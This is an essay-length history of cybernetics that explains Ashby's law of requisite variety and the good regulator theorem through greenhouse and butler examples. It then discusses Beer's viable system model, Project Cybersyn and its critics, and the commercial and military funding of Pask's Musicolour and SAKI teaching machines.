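A gardener who never touches the switch gets six different inside temperatures. If she turns the heater on whenever it is 12 degrees or colder outside, she gets only three: 13, 14 and 15. She cannot get fewer, because no temperature appears twice in the same column. Each one can therefore occur on at most two of the six kinds of day, once with the heater off and once with it on, so two temperatures would cover at most four.

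The general proof is the same. With r disturbances, c responses and no outcome repeated within a column, each outcome can cover at most c rows, so:

number of outcomes ≥ r / c

Here that is 6/2 = 3. With a heater that could add 0, 2 or 4 degrees, the gardener could limit the greenhouse to two temperatures, 14 and 15. With six settings, she could keep it at 15.

The rule against repeats means that if R always gives the same response, each disturbance produces a different outcome. R must also know D's move before responding. Ashby stressed that the law "owes nothing to experiment". An inventor can no more get round it than arrange three objects as the corners of a square. Experiments can only show which table applies in a given situation.

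The law concerns the number of different outcomes, regardless of how good they are. A weak heater that added one degree would also give three temperatures at best, but they would be 11, 13 and 15, and the plants would be colder on some days.

Ashby usually measured variety by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

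Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the weather has a variety of about 2.58 and the heater has a variety of 1, so at least 1.58 bits, the logarithm of 3, remain in the outcome. Each doubling of the number of heater settings can remove one more bit.

When some disturbances are commoner than others, Shannon's entropy, the average uncertainty about what will happen, replaces the simple count. Write H(D), H(R) and H(E) for the entropies of disturbances, responses and outcomes, and H(R|D) for the uncertainty left about the response once the disturbance is known. Then:

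H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The first two expressions are equal because both give the joint entropy of D and R. The next step is the rule against repeats in a new form: with the response fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The last step holds because knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. Rearranging gives:

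H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D)

If the gardener tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to turn on the heater, her responses have one bit of entropy, but the final term, H(R|D), is also one bit, so she gains nothing. Variety in a regulator helps only when its responses depend on the disturbances. Ashby concluded that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity "as a channel of communication", and noted that Shannon had proved much the same about removing noise from a message.

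### The butler's three guests

One of Ashby's exercises violates the simple bound. A butler knows that a guest is coming to dinner, but not which one. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has gin, sherry and some whisky, which none of them drinks.

| Guest | Gin | Sherry |
|---|---|---|
| Mr A | unhappy | happy |
| Mrs B | happy | unhappy |
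| Mr C | unhappy | happy |

The butler can please whichever of the three guests comes, even though he has only two useful drinks. With r/c at 1.5, he should have to accept two outcomes and risk an unhappy guest. He avoids this because sherry pleases both Mr A and Mr C, so "happy" appears twice in the sherry column.

Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes becomes r/(ck), and the logarithmic form subtracts log k from the right-hand side. For the butler, k is 2 and the minimum is 0.75, which allows a single outcome.

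The number k measures how much of the regulator's work its surroundings do. A tortoise's shell reduces the effect of all sorts of bites and blows to almost nothing while the tortoise sits still. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, which needs hardly any responses, with a fencer without armour, who needs a great many because he has to watch his opponent and parry every thrust.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* uses a bacterium as a counterexample to the slogan "only variety can destroy variety". The bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. This is a fair objection to the slogan but not to Ashby's extended law, since many different places may suit the bacterium equally well. The bacterium also acts repeatedly. Choosing between two actions at each of 20 moments gives more than a million possible sequences, and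 Ashby counted whole sequences when he considered regulation over long periods.

Later writers often leave out the assumptions. In The Santiago Boys' interview *Andy Pickering*, Pickering says that to control something he needs as much variety as the thing itself. *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar condition for a system to be stable, although it also states the bound on outcomes. The greenhouse is a counterexample, because a heater with two settings is enough for six kinds of weather if the plants grow well anywhere between 13 and 15 degrees. A large system also does not need a large regulator simply because of its size. Ashby explained that size matters only because larger systems tend to bring more varied disturbances.

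### The gardener and the owner

Ashby distinguished regulation, which keeps disturbances from reaching the outcome, from control, which determines what the outcome should be. In his diagram, a controller C sets the target that the regulator R must follow.

Suppose the gardener works for the owner of the greenhouse. With six settings, from 0 to 5 degrees, she can hold it at 15 in any weather, but at no other temperature. With eight settings, from 0 to 7, she can hold it at 15, 16 or 17, so the owner can choose any of the three and get it. If she has only the original switch, the owner can still name a temperature, but he will get it only when the weather allows. This is why Ashby thought that perfect regulation by R makes complete control by C possible.

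Good regulation also hides trouble from the people it protects. Ashby observed that passengers on an aeroplane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether it is gusty outside, and that a skilled provider's family may live through hard times without noticing. This is pleasant for passengers, but in a company or a state it can leave people unaware of what officials have dealt with on their behalf, or how.

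The book has no theory of who should be C. Ashby assumed throughout that "outside considerations" had settled the goal, such as a cat's need to stay dry, a fish's need to stay wet, or somebody's decision about what a machine should do. His mathematics is the same whether C is an elected council, a tyrant or the gardener herself. He remarked cheerfully that cybernetics and game theory were together the foundations of "the theory of How to get your Own Way". In another exercise, he asked readers what a refrigerator, sunglasses, blinking and a predictor for anti-aircraft gunfire each keep within limits.

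Historians who see cybernetics as a science of command read C and R as an officer and a subordinate, as in mission command. Ashby's diagram also has no arrow from the outcome back to C, so dying plants would not by themselves change a greenhouse owner's mind.

### How much can a dictator control?

Ashby thought the law set limits on rulers and commanders. He asked readers to imagine a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers send the general intelligence at 60 letters a minute, eight hours a day, in a code that carries two bits a letter. That makes 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's 10 million. Even if the general knew everything, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day.

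Ashby then turned to Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly described as total. He argued that the law limited Hitler's power of regulation to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He admitted that only the future could test this claim, and thought its main virtue for now was that it was "exact and uncompromising".

The statement is less reassuring than it seems, because it concerns how many distinctions one man can make, not how much harm he can do. An order to deport everyone in a town takes only a few words. Ashby's next chapter describes a compressed-air crane in which a push of one pound raises a thousand pounds. The crane multiplies the operator's force without giving him any more choices, and an obedient army does the same for a dictator. The regulator can also be more than one man. Hitler had police, informers and clerks, who could watch and respond to far more than he could.

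A ruler can therefore use the law as a guide, even though it implies that he can never control everything. He can narrow the gap between disturbances and responses by hiring more informers and getting their reports faster. He can also narrow it by making his subjects' behaviour less varied, for example by banning newspapers, fixing prices or moving people into identical blocks of flats.

Ashby's own advice was milder. When a regulator is too small for its task, he suggested lowering the standards (which he called "somewhat trivial"), enlarging the regulator, or looking for constraints. A constraint is a pattern that makes the disturbances less varied than they seem. If the gardener discovers that the temperature outside is always either 10 or 13, only two of her six rows can occur, and the original heater will keep the greenhouse at 13. If she can neither lower her standards nor buy a better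 heater, finding a constraint is her only option. Ashby also expected people to choose what to neglect. An economist must decide which part of the economy to attend to, and a psychotherapist must decide which symptoms to leave alone.

Davies (2026), in *nice way and nasty way*, sets out a similar choice in notes towards a "cybernetic theory of history". When a system becomes more complicated, whoever controls it can become smarter, make the system simpler, or control it in less detail. Davies thinks becoming smarter sounds nice but may be impossible. Making the system simpler sounds stupid, but he would call it "industrialisation". People who claim to be getting smarter are often really giving up detailed control, for example when they hire professional managers and delegate to them.

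Davies and Ashby differ most over simplicity. Ashby's regulator looks for a pattern that already exists, as the operators of the Glen Canyon Dam did in timing their floods, while Davies's controller can impose one. Both methods remove rows from the table, but only imposing a pattern changes anything for the people being regulated. For example, a planner might find out that most families already shop on Saturdays, or might order them to do so.

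Simplifying a system can also move the complexity somewhere else. Suppose a telephone company offers its callers four menu options. The company now has only four kinds of call to answer, but a customer whose problem isn't on the menu must deal with it alone. The new system may still appear to have worked perfectly in the company's records.

Davies adds that the variety of the system and that of its controller will come into balance whatever anyone does, and that people can only choose whether it happens "the nice way, or the nasty way". He compares this with the economist Thomas Piketty's point that the return on capital cannot stay above economic growth forever. Davies goes further than Ashby, whose law allows a permanent imbalance in which outcomes keep varying, as they do in an economy that has booms and slumps for centuries. An imbalance can also end in failure rather than balance, since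 Ashby noted that the organism dies when regulation is impossible.

But the law itself contains no distinction between nice and nasty. The inequality holds equally for a government that lets towns run their own affairs and for one that shuts down their councils. Managers have used the law to argue for giving staff more freedom, as Beer did in his viable system model, and writers on AI now apply it to people who oversee machines. A historian has to ask whose choices increased and whose decreased to find out which reading a particular use supports.

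### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, made the stronger claim that building a model of the system is necessary, at least for the best and simplest regulators. Engineers had previously treated modeling as one option among several.

They defined success as minimizing the entropy of the outcomes, and assumed that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities. Suppose the gardener sometimes adds 5 degrees on a 10-degree morning and sometimes 6. Over the year, the greenhouse is at 15 degrees on 70 per cent of days and at 16 on the other 30 per cent, so the outcomes have an entropy of 0.88 bits. If she always added 5 degrees on those mornings, the greenhouse would be at 15 on 80 per cent of days and the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits, so her original policy was not the best.

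The same change improves any regulator that responds to one state of the system in ways that lead to different outcomes. Moving probability towards the more common outcome always lowers the entropy, so the best regulator never mixes outcomes for a single state. It might still alternate between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but this is needlessly complex, and the simplest of the best regulators uses only one of them. It therefore assigns one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

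This is a very weak sense of "model". A note on the butler's cellar door that reads "gin for Mrs B, sherry for the gentlemen" would count. So would a single fixed response, if it always gave the same outcome, so the tortoise's shell could be a model of the animals that bite it. According to the abstract, regulator and system will be isomorphic, meaning that their parts correspond one to one, but the butler's rule is not one to one because it gives two guests the same drink. Low entropy also means only that outcomes are steady, so a greenhouse that is always below freezing has an entropy of zero.

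Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied what it saw could count as a model. In his view, the theorem shows that the best regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the system's state and then chose a response, but not that anything inside the regulator does this. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main result correct but trivial.

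Wentworth also proved a version in which the regulator does have to contain a model. The regulator receives information in two stages and learns which task it faces only in the second, so it has to remember something from the first. A doctor, for example, might read a patient's notes in the morning and not learn until the afternoon which decision she has to make. To remember as little as possible, she would keep the shortest summary that still lets her decide as well as possible. If the possible decisions are varied enough, that summary must contain exactly her probabilities for what might be wrong with the patient, however she writes them down.

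This is a model in the ordinary sense, but it depends on demanding conditions. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions and store information for later, storage has to carry a penalty, and any two different sets of probabilities must require different decisions on at least one task. A thermostat meets none of these conditions in any serious way.

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take these as a sign that the 1970 theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its original setting. They prove instead that whenever an agent can carry out a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. Von Foerster would have liked this result, since it makes the model depend partly on the observer.

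Others want to use the theorem to design AI systems. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) argue that a good regulator could supply a world model, a compressed internal picture that a system can use to predict its surroundings. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A* published the paper in May 2026, according to a notice from the researchers' group, JOPRO (*Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A*, 2026).

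The main addition by Alicea and colleagues is a second level, an internal model that monitors the system and supervises the loop between the system and the regulator, continually checking how well the regulation is working. They also look for cases that challenge the original idea. In one, sand trickles onto a pile until it collapses in avalanches of unpredictable size. Information reaches the regulator in similar bursts. Each burst pushes the regulator away from its target, and it can recover only if there is enough time before the next one.

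These proposals are useful, but they don't repair the 1970 proof, and they rely on a one-to-one match between regulator and system that the proof never established. The paper also warns that a regulator with far more states than its system will do badly, such as one with 20 states regulating a system with 3. Ashby's law doesn't imply this, because a regulator can leave its extra states unused. It may be true of a machine that has to learn which of its states matter, but that needs a separate argument.

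### Pickering's difficulty

The theorem is hard to reconcile with Pickering's view of black boxes. In the Santiago Boys interview, he says that people don't necessarily need to know what goes on inside them, only to have "a performative relation" to them. But Ashby co-wrote a paper concluding that the brain must, without question, model its environment.

In the same paper, Conant and Ashby ranked the homeostat's method, responding only to errors, below others. Ashby had explained in 1956 that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the outcome, the less information it receives about what is disturbing it. Conant and Ashby gave the example of a cow whose brain increases heat production when its blood cools. But if somebody blows ice-cold air past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has sensed the cold. They called correction by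 error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and said that higher animals had evolved to act on the causes of trouble instead. By that standard, Wiener's predictor was a more advanced regulator than the homeostat.

Conant and Ashby's proof is too weak to rule out Pickering's view. A rule that assigns an action to each state need not describe the system at all, so he could accept everything they proved and still regard the regulator as performing. But he would have to reject their interpretation of the proof, which is evidence of what at least one of his cyberneticians believed.

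A stronger defence is that the theorem assumes the system's states have fixed probabilities. Conant and Ashby allowed for slow change, in which case the regulator's model has to change too. But Pickering is most interested in systems that keep producing something new, whose probabilities may shift before anyone can learn them, as they did when pilots changed course under fire. The theorem doesn't apply when that happens, though a homeostat can still find a new setting by trial and error if it survives its early errors.

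## Beer's viable system model

Companies often face this kind of change, in which past odds are a poor guide to future ones. Beer designed an organisation to cope with it by using both of the methods that Conant and Ashby had ranked. People in the workshops correct errors as they happen, while managers above them keep models of the firm and its market and revise the models when a forecast fails. Beer called this design the viable system model in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). About ten years earlier, he had given up trying to run a factory with a pond, and his new design gave human managers the job he had meant for the pond.

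Beer copied the scheme from the human nervous system. People don't have to think about making their heart beat faster when they climb stairs, because lower parts of the nervous system handle it and leave the cortex free for other things. He thought a firm had to work the same way, since it would stop functioning if its directors had to consider every small decision.

### Five systems

| System | Job | In a steel firm |
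|---|---|---|
| One | Operations | The divisions that make and sell steel, each with its own managers |
| Two | Coordination | Shared production figures that keep the divisions from upsetting one another's plans |
| Three | Day-to-day management | An office that divides materials and money among the divisions and checks their work |
| Four | Outlook | Planners who watch markets and technology and simulate the firm's future |
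| Five | Identity | The board, which settles what kind of firm it wants to run |

One person can do several of these jobs. The owner of a corner shop, for example, serves customers (System One) and wonders whether the new supermarket will put her out of business (System Four).

System Two is easy to overlook because it seldom appears on an organisation chart. Beer collected scores of cases in which foremen in related departments kept their work in step by telephoning each other or drinking tea together. In one case, a department slowed down within an eight-hour shift whenever stock built up in a related department twenty miles away, although a team of scientists needed at least three days to measure the same thing properly. Beer warned that firms could destroy such links by automating each department separately, because computers don't, on their own, "develop the trick of shouting to each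 other across the void".

Beer thought System Four was a fiasco in most firms, with its planners scattered among departments that had little to do with one another. He wanted to give it a room, which Pickering says he modelled on the operations rooms of the Second World War. Managers would turn knobs to see how a new plant might affect the firm in later years, and red lights would flash when something went wrong at the levels below. Nobody could bring in paper. Beer hoped senior managers would also use the room as a club.

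Each division is also a viable system with five systems of its own, and the whole firm is an operating unit in something larger, such as a national economy. Beer called this nesting "recursion" and compared it to Russian dolls. The firm's directors therefore see the managers of a rolling mill as part of System One, while the mill's foremen see them as System Three.

### Filtering up and amplifying down

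Ashby's law of requisite variety is a problem for anyone at the top of such a structure. Suppose a firm has four mills, each mill reports ten figures a day, and each figure can be low, normal or high. The forty figures can combine in 3⁴⁰ ways, about 12 billion billion, and no board has that many responses.

Managers cope by filtering what comes up to them and amplifying what they send down. Beer called the deliberate design of these filters and amplifiers variety engineering. If each mill reports only whether it is in trouble, the four reports can combine in just 16 ways. The board, in turn, might decide only that rails matter more than rods this month, and the mills turn that decision into hundreds of job cards that list what to make, on which machine and when.

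Beer's filters worked on ratios. He compared what a workshop does with what it could do with its existing equipment if everything went well, and called the ratio its productivity. If a job should take two hours and productivity is four-fifths, planners allow two and a half hours. A computer calculates how much the ratio usually varies and reports it only when a change is unlikely to be chance. If productivity averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a filter that ignores readings within two standard deviations will suppress about 19 in 20 on ordinary days and report only those below 0.74 or above 0.86.

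Whoever sets the filter also decides what the directors can know. Productivity figures will show that a furnace is broken, but may not show that the men tending it are exhausted. Beer's plans for Chile included a morale index that fell as absenteeism rose, but this index would miss the unhappiness of workers who still turned up every day.

A filter can also hide a disaster, so Beer added alarm signals that bypass the ordinary reports. He called them algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. If a ratio stays outside its limits for longer than an agreed time, the alarm goes to the next level automatically, so a manager can't stop it by putting off reporting the problem.

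### Trouble in the annealing

Beer illustrated coordination with a division, A, that supplies several others in the same firm. He gave no figures, but suppose A anneals steel, heating it and cooling it slowly to make it easier to work. It delivers 100 tons a day, 25 tons to each of Divisions B, E, F and G. One morning a furnace fails, and A's productivity drops from four-fifths to a half.

A belongs to System One, and its own office notices first that the ratio has left its usual range. The managers look for the fault and rewrite the day's plan to allow four hours for each job that used to take two and a half. Output falls to 62.5 tons.

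System Two sends the new ratio to the other four divisions at the same moment, so they can change their plans too. Beer also described what happens in firms that lack a System Two. A's managers may be too proud or too hopeful to announce the problem. Then somebody mentions to B "a bit of trouble in the annealing, old man", and B tries to borrow stock from E, which is now worried about its own supplies. Every division starts to hoard, the finance department objects to the cost of the stock, and soon people are "playing poker with the situation". The divisions may well keep hoarding after the furnace is repaired.

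The managers in System Three have figures from all five divisions. They find that F and G hold two weeks' stock, so they send B and E their usual 25 tons each and divide the remaining 12.5 between F and G. They can also send their own people into A to look at the furnace, which Beer compared to an audit. He thought they needed this direct access because routine reports cover only what somebody expected to matter.

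The planners in System Four ask whether the furnace is worth repairing. Customers are turning to a kind of steel that A cannot treat, so they propose closing A and buying annealed steel from outside. System Three's managers test the proposal on their own models and reject it, because no outside supplier could deliver for three months. The planners then propose patching up the furnace and closing it in a year. Beer expected the two sides to exchange proposals until both could accept one, through the same mutual vetoing he had planned for the U-machine.

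The directors, who make up System Five, have to decide whether a firm that no longer treats its own steel is still the firm they want to run. They already know about the furnace, because A's ratio stayed low long enough to set off an alarm. They approve the closure. All five systems have worked as Beer intended, but A's workers, who will lose their jobs, had no part in the decision except through A's productivity figure.

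### What the whole needs

Beer wanted systems to depend on orders as little as possible. He preferred intrinsic control, in which the ordinary running of a system corrects its errors without anyone intervening. In most firms, for example, if one part, A, supplies steel to another, B, then B has to send A an order form, even though A knows B uses steel every day. Beer called this "a silly procedure" and proposed that A should produce what B consumes. When B uses more steel, its stock falls, which signals A to produce faster.

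Beer held that a viable system should develop as much autonomy in its parts as it can "short of threatening the integrity of the whole", according to *Stafford Beer*, a page on the wiki nLab. For example, head office might require every division to measure its output in the same way but let each one hire and buy as it likes.

But somebody has to decide when the whole is under threat. Head office and strikers may disagree about whether the strike or the firm's wages threaten the firm. Beer gave the last word to the corporation. Writing as if he were a divisional manager, he said it had "the right to inhibit and if necessary to liquidate my autonomous division". He admitted that cybernetics would not remove the problem. Firms that abolish their divisions' autonomy find they can't run everything from the centre, firms that abolish the centre start to fall apart, and many swing from one to the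 other. Beer thought common sense became scarcer at higher levels of management, but it was all he could recommend.

The rule that head office should use its power only when it needs to has a serious gap, because head office also judges when that is. The rule restrains head office only if someone else, such as a court, a union or the divisions voting together, can overrule it, and none of the model's five systems has that job. Without such a body, Beer's autonomy is much like mission command, because head office sets the goal and can take back the freedom it gives.

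### Whom the model serves

In February 1973 the journalist Joseph Hanlon wrote in *New Scientist* that Beer's work in Chile had produced "a tool that vastly increases the power at the top". Beer called the article a "hysterical verbal onslaught".

The systems theorist Werner Ulrich made the case at greater length in 1981, in a critique that Pickering discusses. Ulrich distinguished "purposive" systems, which serve ends chosen by someone outside them, from "purposeful" systems, which can deliberate about their own ends. He considered Beer's model purposive. It contains no goals beyond survival and adaptation, so Ulrich expected the people at the top to supply the rest. The model also includes no test of whether their purposes are right, so even a slave-trading company could have had all five systems working well.

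Ulrich also objected to the automatic alarms. In an ordinary firm, managers learn which bad figures to withhold, and can sometimes protect a struggling workshop from a vindictive boss. An automatic alarm removes this protection. Beer assumed that directors would respond to an alarm with help, as a person looks after a sore foot, but directors sometimes close the workshop instead. Pickering finds it hard to defend Beer on this point.

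Before Ulrich wrote, Beer had already given a general answer to such charges in *Designing Freedom*, his 1973 radio lectures for Canadian listeners. Munger (2023), in *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer*, quotes its description of society as "a dynamic viable system that has liberty as its output". Beer meant that people have to design institutions that produce freedom. Those at the centre lack the variety to direct everyone else, so they should leave most decisions to people on the spot. Where plans have to fit together, each level should be able to reject the other's plans until both accept one. Beer also thought that elections gave citizens too little influence, because an occasional vote "is not a big enough variety amplifier" (quoted in shiftN's *Systems Library*).

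The argument from variety is a weak defence of freedom, since rulers can get round it with more informers or cheaper surveillance. Mutual veto is a better safeguard, but its value depends on who has a veto. In the steel firm, System Three and System Four can veto each other, but both are in head office. Pickering thinks Beer meant the veto to work between all the levels, and complains that the critics never noticed this. The critics had some excuse, since Beer's book calls the line joining the levels a "command axis" and has the heads of divisions "accept the policy-making of the corporation".

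Both sides cite Project Cybersyn, Beer's attempt to apply the model to the Chilean economy under the socialist president Salvador Allende. Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, invited Beer, who first flew out in November 1971. The plan was for each factory to send Santiago about a dozen figures a day by telex, and for computers there to look for unusual changes and warn the factory's managers. By Beer's account, the system covered about 400 enterprises a year later, though System Four's simulation of the whole economy never got beyond experiments. Beer often said that when he drew the box for System Five, meaning the president, Allende exclaimed that it was "el pueblo", the people. Beer's critics could point to October 1972, when truckers went on strike and the government used the telex network to find shortages and direct the trucks it still had. Pickering accepts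 that this was surveillance and command, with no negotiation between levels. In July 1973 Allende's opponents sent Beer word that they would keep the system after taking power, but without the workers' participation. General Pinochet's coup that September ended the project. Cybersyn is a poor test for either side because it was unfinished and ran for only months in an economy under siege. Peter Dorman, a reader commenting on Munger's essay, believes it had no System Two.

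Pickering thinks both sides were right. The critics attacked an ordinary chain of command, which Beer had not designed, but they saw correctly that someone could turn his design into one by switching off the exchanges between levels. This concedes a great deal to the critics, because directors who don't want to listen can switch off the veto that is supposed to protect people from them.

Beer looked for ways to let goals come from below. He proposed giving Chilean television viewers a dial to turn towards "happy" or "unhappy" during a politician's speech. The total would appear on the screen, so viewers would know that the politician could see it too. Beer preferred this to an opinion poll, which limits people to the questions somebody has thought to ask. His son Simon built ten dials, and a group of fifteen friends tried them in Chile. They quickly learned to rig the result, and plotted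 to confuse the lecturer by switching between approval and disapproval. The government never introduced the dials. Pickering takes them as evidence that Ulrich was wrong in principle, but the dials would only have let viewers react to what a politician had already said.

Team syntegrity, Beer's later method for running meetings, goes further. Thirty people write down what they think matters and vote to choose twelve topics. Each topic is assigned to a corner of an imaginary icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 30 edges. Each person is assigned to an edge and joins the discussions of the two topics it connects. Each discussion therefore has five main members, and ideas spread between groups without passing through a centre. In an earlier essay, Pickering reports that Beer called this "perfect democracy". Syntegrity is much closer to the fishing boat, whose owners kept changing their destination,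 than anything in the steel firm is. But the method starts with thirty people already in the room, so someone would still have to invite A's workers.

### The revival and the evidence

Beer has become fashionable again. In 2023 Munger listed a history of Cybersyn, a nine-part podcast and a Cybersyn rug from a streetwear label. Swann, in *Towards an anarchist cybernetics*, reads Beer's work as a guide for groups that want little or no central control.

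Davies used the model in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) to criticise large organisations and explain why they so often make terrible decisions that nobody seems to have made. One of his answers is the "accountability sink", an arrangement in which a rule or procedure replaces a person's decision. For example, a passenger whose flight is cancelled complains to someone at a desk who has no power to change the airline's policy. The airline has cut off the alarm channel in Beer's model, so whoever wrote the policy never hears the complaint.

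Davies wants more bad news to reach the top, while Ulrich worried about what the people at the top would do with it. Their concerns are compatible, because a passenger's complaint may embarrass the airline's directors or cost them some money, whereas a workshop's bad figures may lead to its workers losing their jobs.

None of this shows that organisations built on the model do better. In 1989 Beer published a list of his clients, ranging from a bakery to national governments, but said that he did not claim "success" for massive change. He did say that an experienced practitioner could often find a factory's main problems within a day or two, and that its managers would recognise them at once. That is weak evidence, since people can also recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Pickering refers readers who want case studies to a collection by Beer and his followers,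 who had reasons to think well of the model.

Thomas and van Zwanenberg (2005), in *Stafford Beer in memoriam*, say they think the British National Health Service suffered for ignoring Beer. In 1970 he told its administrators that their information systems should revolve around an electronic record for each patient. He described a very ill man crawling out of bed to a public telephone to ring the hospital and ask about his own condition. From 1983 the service instead appointed general managers and tried to build systems to track costs. It committed £445 million to one programme, and a regional authority lost £43 million on another. In its 1998 strategy, the service admitted that its previous strategy had been too concerned with management information, and called the arguments for electronic records "compelling".

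Beer seems to have been right about the records. But Thomas and van Zwanenberg were friends of his, writing with hindsight, and the failure of other people's schemes doesn't show that his would have worked. Someone could also recommend electronic records without knowing about the five systems.

The model is hard to test because a consultant can fit it to almost any outcome. Beer thought that organisations could be more or less viable, and that many large ones had no System Two. If a firm prospers, the consultant can say that its systems are working well enough, perhaps informally, and if it fails, he can find one that was weak or missing. A fairer test would have consultants examine several dozen similar firms and write down which ones they expected to fail. Ten years later, someone could check whether they had predicted better than an accountant who had seen only the books.

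## Who paid for British cybernetics

Beer made his living advising companies and governments. The other British cyberneticians needed money too, and its source matters to the adaptive reading, which places them in mental hospitals, clubs and amateur workshops. *Cybernetics in Action* credits Pickering with good evidence that the study of adaptation had less to do with "military ranks" than with unconventional places such as R. D. Laing's asylums.

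Pask is a good test case because he had to build things customers would buy. After leaving Cambridge, he and the physicist Robin McKinnon-Wood set up a company, System Research Ltd, to sell versions of machines they had started building as students.

### Lights for nightclubs

Musicolour, which Pask first built in 1953, turned live music into a light show. A microphone picked up the sound, and up to eight filters each responded to one feature of it, such as a band of pitch or, in later versions, the rhythm. Each filter fed a device that brought up a light when the sound rose above a threshold, and the threshold drifted towards the average of the recent sound.

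Suppose the threshold is the average loudness over the past four seconds, and a clarinettist breaks a silence with a held note of loudness 10. The average rises to 2.5 after one second, then to 5, 7.5 and 10. The light stays on for three seconds and goes out in the fourth, because the note is no longer louder than the average. The rising average alone produces this apparent boredom. To get the light back, she has to play louder or pause for a while. She could also move to a pitch that another filter picks up.

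A second mechanism chose the pattern that each light projected. Each filter had eight settings, and its setting also controlled the position of a wheel of patterns or colours. Musicolour tended to choose settings that it had not used for some time and that made the filters' outputs differ from one another. If the music became repetitive, the settings changed and so did the patterns.

No fixed rule linked sounds to lights. Performers learned how the settings changed and could train the machine to pair, for example, high notes with a pattern they liked. Pask wrote that a performer came to see the machine "as an extension of himself". The performer and the machine adjusted to each other, since nobody had decided beforehand what the show should look like.

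Musicolour also lost money. Bird and Di Paolo describe a tour of northern England that needed two vans and five people, and a 1955 show with marionettes at the Boltons Theatre in London that closed after a week of technical trouble. As the debts grew, Pask considered adapting Musicolour for jukeboxes. A regular booking at Churchill's Club in London saved him from bankruptcy. The machine then moved to the Locarno, a ballroom for several thousand people in Streatham, where it controlled 120 kilowatts of lighting, but the dancers hardly noticed it among the exit signs. Pask shelved it in 1957 and concentrated on teaching machines.

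### Training for the office

In 1956 Pask, his wife Elizabeth and McKinnon-Wood applied for a patent on an apparatus for helping people to perform a skill. One of the machines it covered was SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor. SAKI taught people to work a Hollerith key punch, which offices used for punching data onto cards. The operator pressed its twelve keys with one hand.

A trainee starts with four lines of 24 characters. As each character comes up, a light shows her which key to press. When she presses the right key, a capacitor charges until the next character appears. The characters come at a steady rate, so a quick answer leaves more time for charging. The stored charge therefore records how well she knows that key.

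SAKI then repeats her slowest line and uses the charges to set the difficulty of each character separately. If she is quick at 7, the next 7 comes with a dimmer light and less time to answer, but the bright light and extra time return if she starts to miss it. In an earlier design, Pask had made the whole line harder or easier at once, and trainees swung between finding it too hard and too easy.

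Beer tried SAKI as a complete novice and reportedly reached eight keys a second within 45 minutes. Bird and Di Paolo think he was probably pressing single keys rather than the combinations needed for letters, but the figure is still hard to believe, because an expert made at most 10,000 keystrokes an hour, or fewer than three a second. More plausibly, SAKI could bring a novice to expert level in four to six weeks, with two 35-minute sessions each working day. Pask said it cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent.

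teachingmachin.es (2018), a catalogue of teaching machines, gives SAKI's price as $3,000. A company called Cybernetic Developments bought the rights in 1961, and customers bought or leased fifty machines. Some of them had to be persuaded to train anyone on SAKI, since they preferred to own it as a status symbol.

Musicolour and its performers could settle into any stable pattern, but SAKI's trainees had to reach a fixed speed and accuracy. Bird and Di Paolo say this requirement was there for commercial reasons. Pask stressed trainees' freedom to organise the skill in their own way, while Beer concluded his account of his session, "In short, you are being conditioned." Both descriptions are fair, because the trainee could find her own way of learning the keys but her employer decided how fast she had to be.

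### Radar and the Air Force

Pask was selling the same idea for military skills by the time Musicolour closed. Time's *Electronic Schoolteacher* reported on a machine that he and McKinnon-Wood had built under contract with the Solartron Electronic Group to teach routine skills such as typing and running radar equipment. They had shown it at the Physical Society in London. *Gordon Pask Publications* (2023) lists an article of April 1957 called "A Teaching Machine for Radar Training". Pask's Eucrates, another Solartron machine, dates from 1956 and cost at least $15,000, five times as much as SAKI.

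In the 1960s the United States Air Force paid for his research through its European office. Pask and Scott (1969), in *Research into the Adaptively Controlled Instruction of Compensatory Tracking Skills*, cite final reports of 1964 and 1967 on two earlier Air Force contracts, so the support lasted at least five years. The 1969 report does not give the value of the contract. (Mirowski named the Office of Naval Research as Pask's long-standing sponsor. The Navy may have paid him as well, but these contracts were with the Air Force.)

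For the 1969 study, Pask and Scott recruited 64 students and "coffee bar inhabitants", aged between 13 and 27, and paid them ten shillings an hour. Each pressed buttons to keep a needle in the middle of a dial while random pushes knocked it aside. Pask and Scott told the recruits they were controlling a simulated space vehicle. Half of them trained with the pushes at full strength throughout. For the other half, a counter running from 0 to 15 set the strength. After every 16 trials, the counter went up a step if the person had done well, went down a step if they had done badly, and otherwise stayed the same.

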